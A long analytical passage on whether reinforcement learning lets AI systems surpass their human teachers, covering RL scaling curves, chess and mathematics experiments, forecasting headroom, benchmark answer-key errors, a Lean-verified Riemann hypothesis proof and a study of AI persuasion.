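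Longer RL training can reduce the range of problems a model can solve, or it can teach the model a new task. Yue and colleagues' model had lost five points of pass@256 after 450 steps, while Sun and colleagues' model made little visible progress for about that long before it succeeded. An evaluator who stopped the second experiment during those steps would have concluded that RL couldn't teach the task.

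The clearest gains on problems the base model never solved also required something to help the model reach its first successes. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, this was partial credit or practice on a related task, and in Cai and colleagues' it was probably the teacher's solutions. Abdulsalam and colleagues included easier problems in their RL training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly concludes that protecting a model's rare successes during RL preserves the range of problems it can solve, but that extending this range takes something more, such as distillation, a sequence of increasingly hard problems, search or tools.

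The base model therefore seems to limit what ordinary RL can achieve on familiar problems, but developers can sometimes raise that limit. A forecaster needs to know how good the base model is and what training problems and other help developers will provide. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about much larger models with much longer RL training.

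### What pass@k cannot show

Some problems will appear "newly solved" even if training changed nothing, because a model can fail repeatedly at a problem it occasionally solves. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256. Evaluators can check for this by testing the base model twice, or by counting the problems that only the base model solved as well as those that only the trained model solved.

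There is also no natural upper limit on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution to any problem. They reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which they consider practical. On a task that takes days or costs thousands of pounds per attempt, even 128 may be too many.

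A rare success is also useful only if someone can recognise it. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 1,000 programs and keep the one that works, but a patient given 1,000 different diagnoses can't tell which one is correct. For that patient, a model that usually gives the correct diagnosis has a valuable ability that the base model lacked in practice, even if both models have the same pass@1,000.

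The answer can also depend on the size of the task being tested. In the five-step example, RL raised the success rate on each step from 10% to 80%. An evaluator who tested single steps would say that RL had made an existing ability more reliable. An evaluator who tested only the whole problem would probably see no successes in 1,024 attempts before RL and many afterwards, and would say that RL had created a new ability.

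## Whether the gains level off, and whether the starting data predicts where

A developer who keeps paying for reinforcement learning (RL) needs to know when scores will stop rising, whether RL creates new abilities or only makes rare successes common. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this question in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Most of their runs trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they measured the model's average success rate on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training.

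### An S-shaped curve

After an early stretch, the success rate R in the stable runs closely followed

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is the amount of RL computation and R₀ is the starting success rate. A is the upper limit. M is the midpoint, the amount of computation at which the run has made half of its eventual gain. B is the steepness. Plotted against the logarithm of C, the curve rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens.

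Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, leaving out the earliest 1,500. The curve predicted the next 50,000 well and put the upper limit at 64.5%. That limit applies to one model, one training method and one set of problems, which the model worked through repeatedly.

### Why early results can't fix the limit

Two invented runs show the difficulty. Both start at a success rate of 20%. The first has an upper limit of 60%, a midpoint of 4 and a steepness of 1. The second has a limit of 90%, a midpoint of 12.5 and a steepness of 0.8.

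| RL computation | Run with a limit of 60% | Run with a limit of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 40.1% |
| 16 | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 64 | 57.6% | 75.1% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 84.3% |

The first three measurements differ by at most about 0.2 points. If the model attempts each of 1,000 problems once, chance typically shifts its score by about 1.5 points, so an evaluator who stopped at 4 couldn't tell the runs apart.

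The predicted limit also depends on the formula. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run. It put the limit at 100% when they left out the first 1,500 hours and at 74% when they left out the first 5,000. The run flattened near 65%, so the S-shaped curve was much better here. But every S-shaped curve of this kind has an upper limit, so a good fit to early data isn't evidence that the limit exists.

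Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a formula that has no limit, in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and a copy of it on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas fitted about equally well. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The mathematics run stayed closer to the formula with no limit, while the mixed run levelled off. The mathematics run might also have levelled off later, since 350 steps is short compared with the 7,400 in Khatri and colleagues' longest run.

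### What raised the limit

Khatri and colleagues found that the fitted limit varied by about 2 points between identical runs, and that several changes raised it by more than that.

| Change | Limit before | Limit after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 61% | 64.5% |
| Larger batches of attempts for each update | 61% | 64.5% |
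| A much larger model | 61% | 71% |

The first change fixed a mismatch between the processors that generated the model's attempts and those that trained the model on them. Rounding made the two sets calculate slightly different probabilities. An evaluator who saw the run level off at 52% might have concluded that the base model could not improve further, when rounding error caused much of the problem.

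The loss function, which determines how strongly each attempt changes the model, also made a large difference. Other choices mainly affected speed. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into one method, then undid them one at a time. Most of these versions had nearly the same limit, including the one with less precise arithmetic, so the effect of a change can depend on the rest of the method.

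Some changes that raise the limit look bad at first. The run with longer answers needed about 11,300 GPU-hours to reach its midpoint, compared with 2,500 for the standard run. A developer who compared them early would have picked the standard run, which had the lower limit.

### Whether pretraining predicts the result

Khatri and colleagues didn't vary how much human data their models had learned from. Shen and colleagues did this with their chess models. They took 36 models pretrained on different amounts of human play, in four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters, through two more stages:

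1. Each model learned from examples that listed several possible continuations of a chess puzzle and then chose one. A chess engine could pick the best of the listed continuations, so this stage could add information that wasn't in the human games.
2. The model practised on other puzzles by RL. It earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

The best predictor of a model's score after RL was its pretraining loss, which measures how poorly it predicts human games it hasn't seen. Models with lower loss tended to score higher. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 after a small amount of RL and −0.99 after a large amount, where −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always scored higher.

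Shen and colleagues summarise their results on the harder puzzles with the formula

score = f(loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − 20),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on RL. The first term is the score at C = 10²⁰, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. They estimate that

f(loss) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × loss).

A loss of 0.55 gives a score of 14%, and a loss of 0.50 gives 24%. Predicting each run from the others, using only its model size and amount of pretraining data, gave a typical error of about 2 percentage points. Predicting all the runs of the largest size from the smaller ones gave an error of about 5 points, so the formula is less reliable for bigger models.

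More pretraining data also made RL more productive. Ten times as much data raised g by about 1.7 percentage points, so the lead of a better-pretrained model tended to grow during RL. A similar pattern appeared in mathematics when Shen and colleagues ran RL on 14 checkpoints of a language model with about 1 billion parameters, taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens into pretraining. The checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster.

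The formula assumes steady gains from each tenfold increase in RL, but Shen and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean improvement is unlimited. They could estimate an upper limit only for the 20-million-parameter models, because larger ones would have needed about ten times more RL. Across ten runs, the estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with a lower pretraining loss generally had higher limits. This counts against the idea that human data affect only how quickly a student learns, although all ten runs used the same model size and RL method.

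But these experiments vary the amount of human data, not the skill of the players. Shen and colleagues sampled games to balance player ratings between 800 and 3000. They didn't compare models trained on weaker players' games with models trained on stronger players' games, though they point out that their setup would allow it.

Pretraining loss can't fill this gap, because it can be compared fairly only between models trained on similar games. A thousand games with the same opening are easy to predict, so a model trained and tested on them could have a very low loss and still be poorly prepared for puzzles. To test the effect of skill, researchers could pretrain one model on games between 1000-rated players and another on the same number of games between 2000-rated players, then train both with RL until their scores leveled off.

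### What RL changed in individual moves

Shen and colleagues also examined how RL changed one 50-million-parameter model's choice of moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On harder puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy ones.

One hard puzzle shows both effects. After pretraining, the model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95% and almost never chose the correct one. During RL, the correct move became the most probable, but a different wrong move kept a substantial probability.

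These changes differ from the effect of a low temperature. Shen and colleagues looked for the single temperature that would best turn the model's move probabilities before RL into those after it. By their measure, that temperature explained only 17% of the change. RL with a check can therefore do more than the vote that lets an imitator pass its teachers. But if RL strengthens wrong moves on the hardest puzzles, more of the same training may not fix them, which could be one reason scores level off.

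### Better starting points from the same demonstrations

A developer can also improve the starting point without better teachers. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. Some agents only imitated expert demonstrations. Others also tried different actions in the situations the experts had faced and learned from the results, without rewards. One method trained the agent to predict the result of each action, such as an error message after it entered an invalid date. Another trained it to explain why the expert's action was better.

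On the shopping task, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 42% of the time after imitation alone and 60% after it had also learned to predict results. An 8-billion-parameter model did better when trained on an eighth of the demonstrations plus this kind of experience than when trained to imitate all of them.

Zhang and colleagues then gave agents the same RL training on three tasks: shopping, household chores in a text-based simulator, and answering questions with a search tool. The agents that had learned from their own actions finished ahead on all three. Their lead sometimes grew and sometimes narrowed during RL, but they never fell behind. Models that started RL without any imitation training did worst.

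The expert demonstrations all came from the same source, so their quality alone couldn't have predicted these differences. Each agent's performance just before RL would have been a better predictor. But every agent had the same number of RL steps, so it is unclear whether the better starting points raised the final limit or only gave the agents a head start.

### When a model judges its own answers

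In self-training, the model also supplies the check. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, study a version with three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem.
2. It scores them, discards those with low scores and keeps the remaining answer it is most confident in.
3. It trains itself to give the answers it kept.

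The "solver-verifier gap" is the difference in quality between the answers the model keeps and the ones it normally writes. This gap drives the process that Huang and Block call "sharpening", but Sun and colleagues also model how the gains change over time.

They assume that the model's solving and checking both improve in proportion to the remaining gap, and that solving improves faster. The gap then shrinks, and progress slows exponentially towards a limit. In the simplest case, where the gap closes completely,

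total gain in solving = initial gap × a / (a − b),

where a and b are the rates at which solving and checking improve. Suppose the model's usual answers have a quality of 50, the ones it keeps have a quality of 62, and solving improves four times as fast as checking. The total gain is 12 × 4/3 = 16, so both end at 66. The model passes the initial quality of its own checking, but only by 4 points.

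In experiments on several language models, the measured gains followed this pattern and levelled off. But Sun and colleagues mostly measure quality by how confident a model is in its answers. A model can become more confident without being right more often, so these results are weaker evidence about accuracy.

The limit also depends on the assumption that solving improves faster than checking. If both improved at the same rate, the gap between them would never close, and the equations would predict endless gains. Equal improvement seems unlikely when the model trains only on writing answers, but a developer who found a way to keep improving the checker could push the limit much higher.

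Sun and colleagues also used a different model for a limited amount of the checking. This improved the final result, and when they used it during training made little difference. The gain is still limited by what the second model can recognise, whereas a proof checker, or the rules of Go in AlphaGo Zero's training loop, sets no such limit.

### One run and a series of models

AI progress can continue after one training run plateaus, because the next run can start from a larger model or one with more pretraining, use a better method, or train on new problems. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL computation. Solutions that one model finds and that pass an automatic check can also serve as demonstrations for the next model.

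The evaluation organisation METR tracks progress across many models by their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

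Growth like this is compatible with a limit on every run. Suppose the first model can handle tasks of one hour, and each later model starts where the one before it levelled off. The total then depends on how much each run adds:

| Number of runs | Every run doubles the time horizon | Each run adds half as many doublings as the last | Run n adds 1/n of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
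| 2 | 4 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 8 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 4.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ hours | 4.0 hours | 36 hours |

In the middle case, the series can never pass 4 hours. In the last case, the gains also shrink with every run, but the total has no upper limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number. So shrinking gains from one model to the next don't prove that a series is approaching a limit.

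Continued gains depend on whether developers can keep raising the starting point, and some ways of doing so will run out. Shen and colleagues estimate that even an ideal predictor of human chess games would have a loss of about 0.41, because people's moves are partly unpredictable. At that loss, their formula gives a puzzle score of about 68% for C = 10²⁰. This extrapolates well beyond the data they used to fit the formula, so the exact figure is doubtful. But a series of models that improved only by learning more from human games would eventually gain very little from each new round of pretraining, and would need more RL, better methods or another source of data.

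METR's trend combines all these sources of progress, so we can't tell from it how much came from RL or how long each source will last. It also measures progress over time, and developers have been spending more on each new generation of models. The time horizon could therefore keep doubling every few months even if each doubling cost more than the last, as the discovery argument implies for systems that have passed their teachers.

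## How much room lies above the teachers, and whether a test can show it

A student's scores can also level off because the task leaves nothing more to gain. Suppose two students' scores rise from 60% to 80%, then 88%, then 90%, and stay there. One predicts tosses of a loaded coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and has learned to guess heads every time. The other does long multiplication and gets one problem in ten wrong because it never learned to handle zeros. Their charts look the same, but only the student doing multiplication can still improve.

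If another system scores higher on the same task, the student, rather than the task, limited the score. If no system does, the limit could still be a weakness that all existing systems share. An RL curve that flattens is ambiguous in the same way unless the evaluator knows what a perfect performance would score.

### Solved games and chess

In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and most children learn to play perfectly. A student that has learned perfect play from its teachers can't improve. Evaluators can measure the room for improvement exactly in a solved game like this, because they can compare every move with the best one.

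Nobody has solved chess, so evaluators can only set a lower limit on how much better than people it is possible to play. Engines now win nearly all ordinary games against people, so handicap games are more informative. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander writes that when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have given people the advantage again. Engines can now give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, so the best people must be at least that far from perfect play. Engines took a little longer to gain ground on the third pawn than on the first two, but Alexander thinks it is too soon to call this a plateau.

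### Alexander's estimate for forecasting

The rules of chess determine the best move, but world events depend partly on chance, and nobody knows how much. Alexander tries to estimate how well any system could forecast them, using a rough scale based on results from the forecasting site Metaculus. An average person scores 0, and someone who gives every event a 50% chance scores −20. The best AI forecasters score about 30, professional human forecasters score 35, and Samotsvety, possibly the world's best forecasting team, scores between 40 and 50. Perfect foresight would score 100.

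Alexander then makes three guesses about the highest possible score, each based on a different comparison. To show what the scores mean, he imagines a prediction market that gives an event a 50% chance. The last column shows the average probability that the best possible AI would give the event, in cases where the event happens.

| Assumption | Highest score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains as much over people as prediction markets gained over simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
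| AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beat the best forecasters of 2010 | 65 | 56% |
| The best forecasters are as far from the limit as the best chess players are | 85 | 62% |

These estimates depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and one reviewer told Alexander that 40 was more realistic in messier conditions. A score of 50 puts Samotsvety 15 points ahead of the professionals, and adding another 15 gives the 65 in the table. If the score is 40, the lead is only 5 points and the same method gives 45.

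The chess comparison is the most speculative. Alexander treats a three-pawn handicap as three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and applies the same multiple to Samotsvety's lead over the professionals. But people need not be equally far from the limit in chess and forecasting, since chess has no element of chance.

An improvement from 50% to 54% sounds tiny, but it can hide much bolder forecasts. Suppose the market gives 50% to every event on a long list. An AI gives 64% to half of the events and 36% to the others, and both figures turn out to be accurate. Among the events that happen, its average forecast is

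0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.54.

By the same calculation, an average of 62% could come from forecasts of about 75% and 25%.

Alexander also points out that a fixed list of questions leaves out part of a forecaster's job. A better forecaster might notice a risk, such as a new pandemic, before anyone had thought to ask about it. So there could be more headroom in forecasting as a whole than on the test.

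### Reeves's case that little room is left

Alexander puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. He compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. When two top sports teams meet, home advantage and news about the players help a little, but the result is still close to a coin flip.

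Reeves thinks AI will eventually be far better than people at most other tasks, but that forecasting is an exception, a little like Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. Reeves is also talking only about the next couple of years, and accepts that a true superintelligence might do better.

The main evidence is a 2010 study that Reeves co-wrote. It found that prediction markets' errors were only about 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports results, and 6% smaller for films' box office takings. If markets full of motivated people barely beat a simple formula, the formula may already capture most of what anyone could predict.

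Alexander replies that the gains look small because even very useful information makes little difference in sports. Adding the teams' records to a model that knew only which team was at home reduced its error by 0.8 percentage points. The market reduced it by another 0.4 points, half as much as the records had. Leagues also try to keep games unpredictable, for example by capping team salaries.

Reeves and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They looked separately at American football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which should be easier to predict. The markets still had only a small advantage over a model based on the teams' records.

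Alexander's stronger evidence comes from questions about world politics. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Prediction markets improved on that by about 0.04 in sports, while Metaculus's professional forecasters improved on it by 0.13 in politics. The limit in sports therefore doesn't apply to politics. But the professionals' remaining score of about 0.12 could be mostly chance or mostly missed information, and neither writer can measure how much of it comes from each.

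Evaluators could get some evidence by averaging an AI's forecasts with those of the best human forecasters. If the average predicted events better than either did alone, neither had reached the limit of how well events can be predicted.

### When people define the right answer

For some tasks, human judgment is the standard of success. Cunningham's example is reading comprehension, since a sentence has a certain meaning only if people generally understand it that way. A model can still beat individual people by being more consistent, or beat amateurs when experts wrote the answers. But the super-strong standard, one of Cunningham's four for beating people, is essentially out of reach, because a model can't understand a sentence better than everyone who speaks the language.

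Choosing which sense of a word a writer intended is a task of this kind. For years, the best systems got only about 79–83% of the answers right on a standard English test. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, found that bad labels were part of the cause, though researchers had assumed it was the systems' design. The team had recent language models relabel an old set of training examples, then retrained three older systems on it without changing their design. All three improved by several points, including on tests whose answers the team had not changed.

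The researchers also had three professional lexicographers review suspicious answers in a test set, which led them to change 211 answers and remove 56 questions. The best models score about 95% on the corrected test. The lexicographers often disagreed on the hard questions, where their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers merged closely related word senses, the lexicographers agreed more often and the models' accuracy rose. With most ways of merging the senses, the best model agreed with the lexicographers about as well as they agreed with each other. Where competent speakers still disagree, there may be no right answer for a better model to find.

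### Errors in the answer key

A test can also hide headroom. Suppose the answer key for a 1,000-question test is wrong on 60 questions. A perfect system would score 94%, while a system that copied the key's errors would score 100%.

| System | Matches the key where it is right | Matches the key where it is wrong | Test score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 940 | 0 | 94% | 100% |
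| Makes some errors and shares most of the key's | 910 | 50 | 96% | at most 92% |
| Copies the key | 940 | 60 | 100% | 94% |

If a student began by sharing most of the answer key's errors and then learned to answer every question correctly, its score would fall by two points. An evaluator might take this as a sign that training had gone too far.

Some real systems seem to match the errors in an answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for wrong labels in tests of reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The audit suggests that the model had seen the test answers during training or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the test.

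The opposite problem, in which an answer key penalises correct answers, can be large. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong. On three sets drawn from public exercises and exams, they blamed the question, the reference answer or the grading for 148 of the 152 apparent errors. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the automatic grader gave it no credit even though the reference answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity.

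On a harder set of physics questions written by experts, the model's score rose from 47% to 79% after the review. This exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers removed flawed questions and looked for flaws only where the model had failed every attempt. The set shrank from 202 questions to 116, and the model's correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91. A test on condensed matter physics gives clearer evidence, because the experts kept 49 of its 50 questions, repairing 29 of them. The model's score on that test rose from 61% to 87%.

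Benchmarks built from questions that models get wrong are especially likely to have this problem. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images have the wrong label, and a model correctly identifies 98% of the rest. It makes 198 real mistakes and also appears to fail on the 100 mislabelled images. If developers made a new benchmark from these 298 images, 34% of its labels would be wrong, compared with 1% in the original set. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar share in practice. Its two judges agreed that 36% of the labels they examined were wrong, and correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53%.

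In translation, models have overtaken the human translations that evaluators use as references. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) analysed an annual competition in which experts mark errors in both human and machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of the six language pairs examined. In 2024, a machine came first in all three, and the human translations ranked between second and ninth. Depending on the year and language pair, experts found at least one error in 19–87% of the human-translated passages. The human translators may not have been the best available, so these results show only that machines beat the translators who produced the references.

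Automatic scores based on those human translations can then be misleading. Kim and colleagues took 288 passages for which a second human translation had no marked errors, and scored that translation by how many short strings of characters it shared with the first. When the first translation was also free of errors, higher scores correlated weakly with better expert ratings (0.14). When the first translation contained errors, higher scores correlated with worse ratings (−0.16).

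### Tests that need no teacher's answer

Evaluators can avoid these problems by using the kinds of checks that RL relies on, such as won games, working programs and verified proofs, or by waiting to see what happens in the world.

A test also needs a scale with enough room at the top. If it checks only whether a program gives the right output, a student that always passes already has the highest possible score. If it also measures how fast the program runs, it can still detect improvement, even if no person has written a program that fast. In chess, a handicap likewise leaves room to measure improvement when a student already wins every even game.

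Separating skill from luck using real outcomes can take a long time. When the market gives 50%, the AI that forecasts 64% or 36% would have an average lead in Brier score of about 0.02 per question, but its lead on any single question would typically vary by about 0.13. It would need about 190 unrelated questions before its average lead was twice the margin that chance typically produces. An AI that forecast 75% or 25% would need only about 50. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes a developer who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% and prediction markets by similar margins, but warns that the stock market result could be luck.

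### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides the clearest example of a result that no teacher could have supplied. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

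The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, on four grounds:

1. Experts had already checked the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several independent programs accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

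This check didn't require anyone to understand the argument or have an existing proof to compare it with. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check of all 175,187 files also found no errors, and that a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines passed its checks on November 26. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was much less complete. On November 22 it was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove.

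The proof therefore shows that a system can go beyond every human source and that a test can confirm it. Claude had no finished proof to copy. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different one without AI, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he describes the 940-page draft as far from ready.

It is harder to say how much of the achievement was Claude's. Alpöge chose the ideas to combine and guided the early work, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof also doesn't show whether imitation or RL made it possible.

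People also disagree about what the proof implies for other tasks. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research.

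Both could be right, because a wedding can't be checked the way a proof can. The proof is strong evidence that progress is possible without a human answer to copy when an exact check exists. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where checks are slow or unreliable, and it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left, even in mathematics.

The proof also surprised almost everyone. Until shortly before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035. When someone asked Claude for the chance of one within 40 days, it answered 0.05%. According to Alpöge's timeline, the work was finished on November 16, four days before the announcement. During those four days, the outcome was nearly certain to anyone who knew about the proof. Some of the headroom in forecasting may therefore require better information, however well a forecaster reasons.

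### Persuasion measured in donations

Reeves doubts that AI is already better than people at persuasion, and in 2023 Cunningham found no study that clearly showed it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that it now is, at least in text conversations. In one of four experiments, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional canvasser, or with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity.

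Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by 21p. No expert had to judge which arguments were better, so the result doesn't depend on people recognising good persuasion.

The other experiments measured changes in political opinions. On a 100-point scale, AI shifted people's views 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and none of the human persuaders clearly outperformed it. But the AI wrote an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

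The AI's lead over the debaters therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can write in the time available. That advantage may not keep growing, because people can read only so much. It also doesn't depend on accuracy, since the total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

The size of the advantage also depends on which outcome is measured. The first donation showed a threefold advantage, but when the researchers offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. An evaluator who measured only the later donation would therefore find no clear advantage. On political opinions, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable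 0.4.

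## How a forecaster should change an estimate when a system passes its teachers

Even a sound test result leaves a forecaster to decide how far to change an estimate. When a student beats its teachers, the forecaster should compare how likely that was if improvement will continue with how likely it was if the gain is limited. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule turns that ratio into an update:

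new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the result looks.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds and then learns three things about a student, one after another. All the probabilities are invented.

| Result | Probability if improvement will continue | Probability if the gain is limited | Likelihood ratio | Updated chance that improvement will continue |
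|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student beats its average teacher | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| It beats the best teacher on each question | 60% | 15% | 4 | 81% |
| It is still improving after ten times more training | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

The first result hardly matters, because almost any competent imitator beats its average teacher. The second is Cunningham's super-strong standard, which a system rarely meets by pooling expertise when answers are simply right or wrong. By the time of the third result, most gains that have a limit should have reached it. If the student had levelled off instead of continuing to improve, the likelihood ratio would have been 20/80, or a quarter, and the estimate would have dropped from 81% back to 51%.

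These ratios don't apply to every task. When teachers give numerical estimates, averaging alone may beat the closest teacher on each question. If this possibility raises the probability of the second result under the limited view from 15% to 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the estimate reaches only 56%. Beating the best single teacher can also be weak evidence. For example, the first ChessFormer probably gained most of its 500-point lead by averaging.

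The final estimate also depends on the starting one. A forecaster who began at 10%, perhaps because the student was training on its own unchecked outputs, would end at 65% after the same three results.

### When the results are not independent

Multiplying the ratios in the table assumes that, under each view, one result doesn't make another more likely. But a student whose limit is very distant would probably produce both the second and third results. Suppose that when the gain is limited, 70% of the students that beat the best teacher on each question also keep improving through ten times more training. The last ratio is then 80/70, or 1.14, and the final estimate falls from 94% to 83%.

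Similar tests cause the same problem. Five mathematics tests with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would multiply the odds by 1,024 if they were independent. But if the student saw all five answer keys during training, its scores provide almost no evidence that it has passed its teachers.

A forecaster also needs to know how many runs the developer tried. Suppose a developer trains ten students and publishes only the best curve. If a student with a limited gain has a 20% chance of still improving at the end, the chance that at least one of ten does is

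1 − 0.8^10 = 89%.

Under the other view it is almost 100%. A published curve that is still rising then has a ratio of only about 1.1. This calculation assumes the runs are independent, but even partly related runs would weaken the evidence.

### Training on weak, middling and strong demonstrations

The most informative experiment on data quality would train identical students on demonstrations by weak, middling and strong teachers. The sets of demonstrations should be as similar as possible in size, variety and the situations they cover. Each student should then get the same further training until its score stops rising.

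If the students still differ in skill at the end of training, the demonstrations limit how good a student can become. If they all finish at about the same level, well above the strong teachers, the demonstrations only gave them a head start. A forecaster would then have one less reason to expect a limited gain, though the students might all have reached some other limit.

A model that is too small can produce this second pattern even when the demonstrations matter. The experiment therefore needs at least two sizes of model, as the following invented Elo ratings show.

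| What limits the students | Small model: weak, middling, strong data | Large model: weak, middling, strong data |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations | 1400, 1700, 2000 | 1400, 1700, 2000 |
| The model's size | 1500, 1500, 1500 | 1900, 1900, 1900 |
| Size at first, then the demonstrations | 1500, 1500, 1500 | 1600, 1900, 2200 |

An evaluator who tested only the small model couldn't tell the last two cases apart. This is one reason to be careful with the ChessFormers, which all finished near 1500 despite their different teachers. Stopping training too early causes the opposite mistake. If weak demonstrations make a student learn four times more slowly, two students stopped at the same point will show a gap that more training would have closed.

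Published comparisons cover parts of this experiment. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) used ten demonstrations to give an RL student initial estimates of how promising each situation was. It compared demonstrations from a fully trained agent with those from an agent whose training stopped as soon as it could complete the task reliably but inefficiently. The weaker demonstrations slowed learning for a simulated running robot and slightly affected the final score in a spacecraft-landing task. But both sets showed successful attempts, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of skill.

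*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) sorted demonstrations by score and kept only the best or worst 60–90%. On a simple pole-balancing task, two methods continued to beat the best demonstrations they had seen even as the data got worse. Results on the other tasks depended more on the method. The best 60% and the worst 60% of a collection also share a third of their demonstrations, which weakens the comparison.

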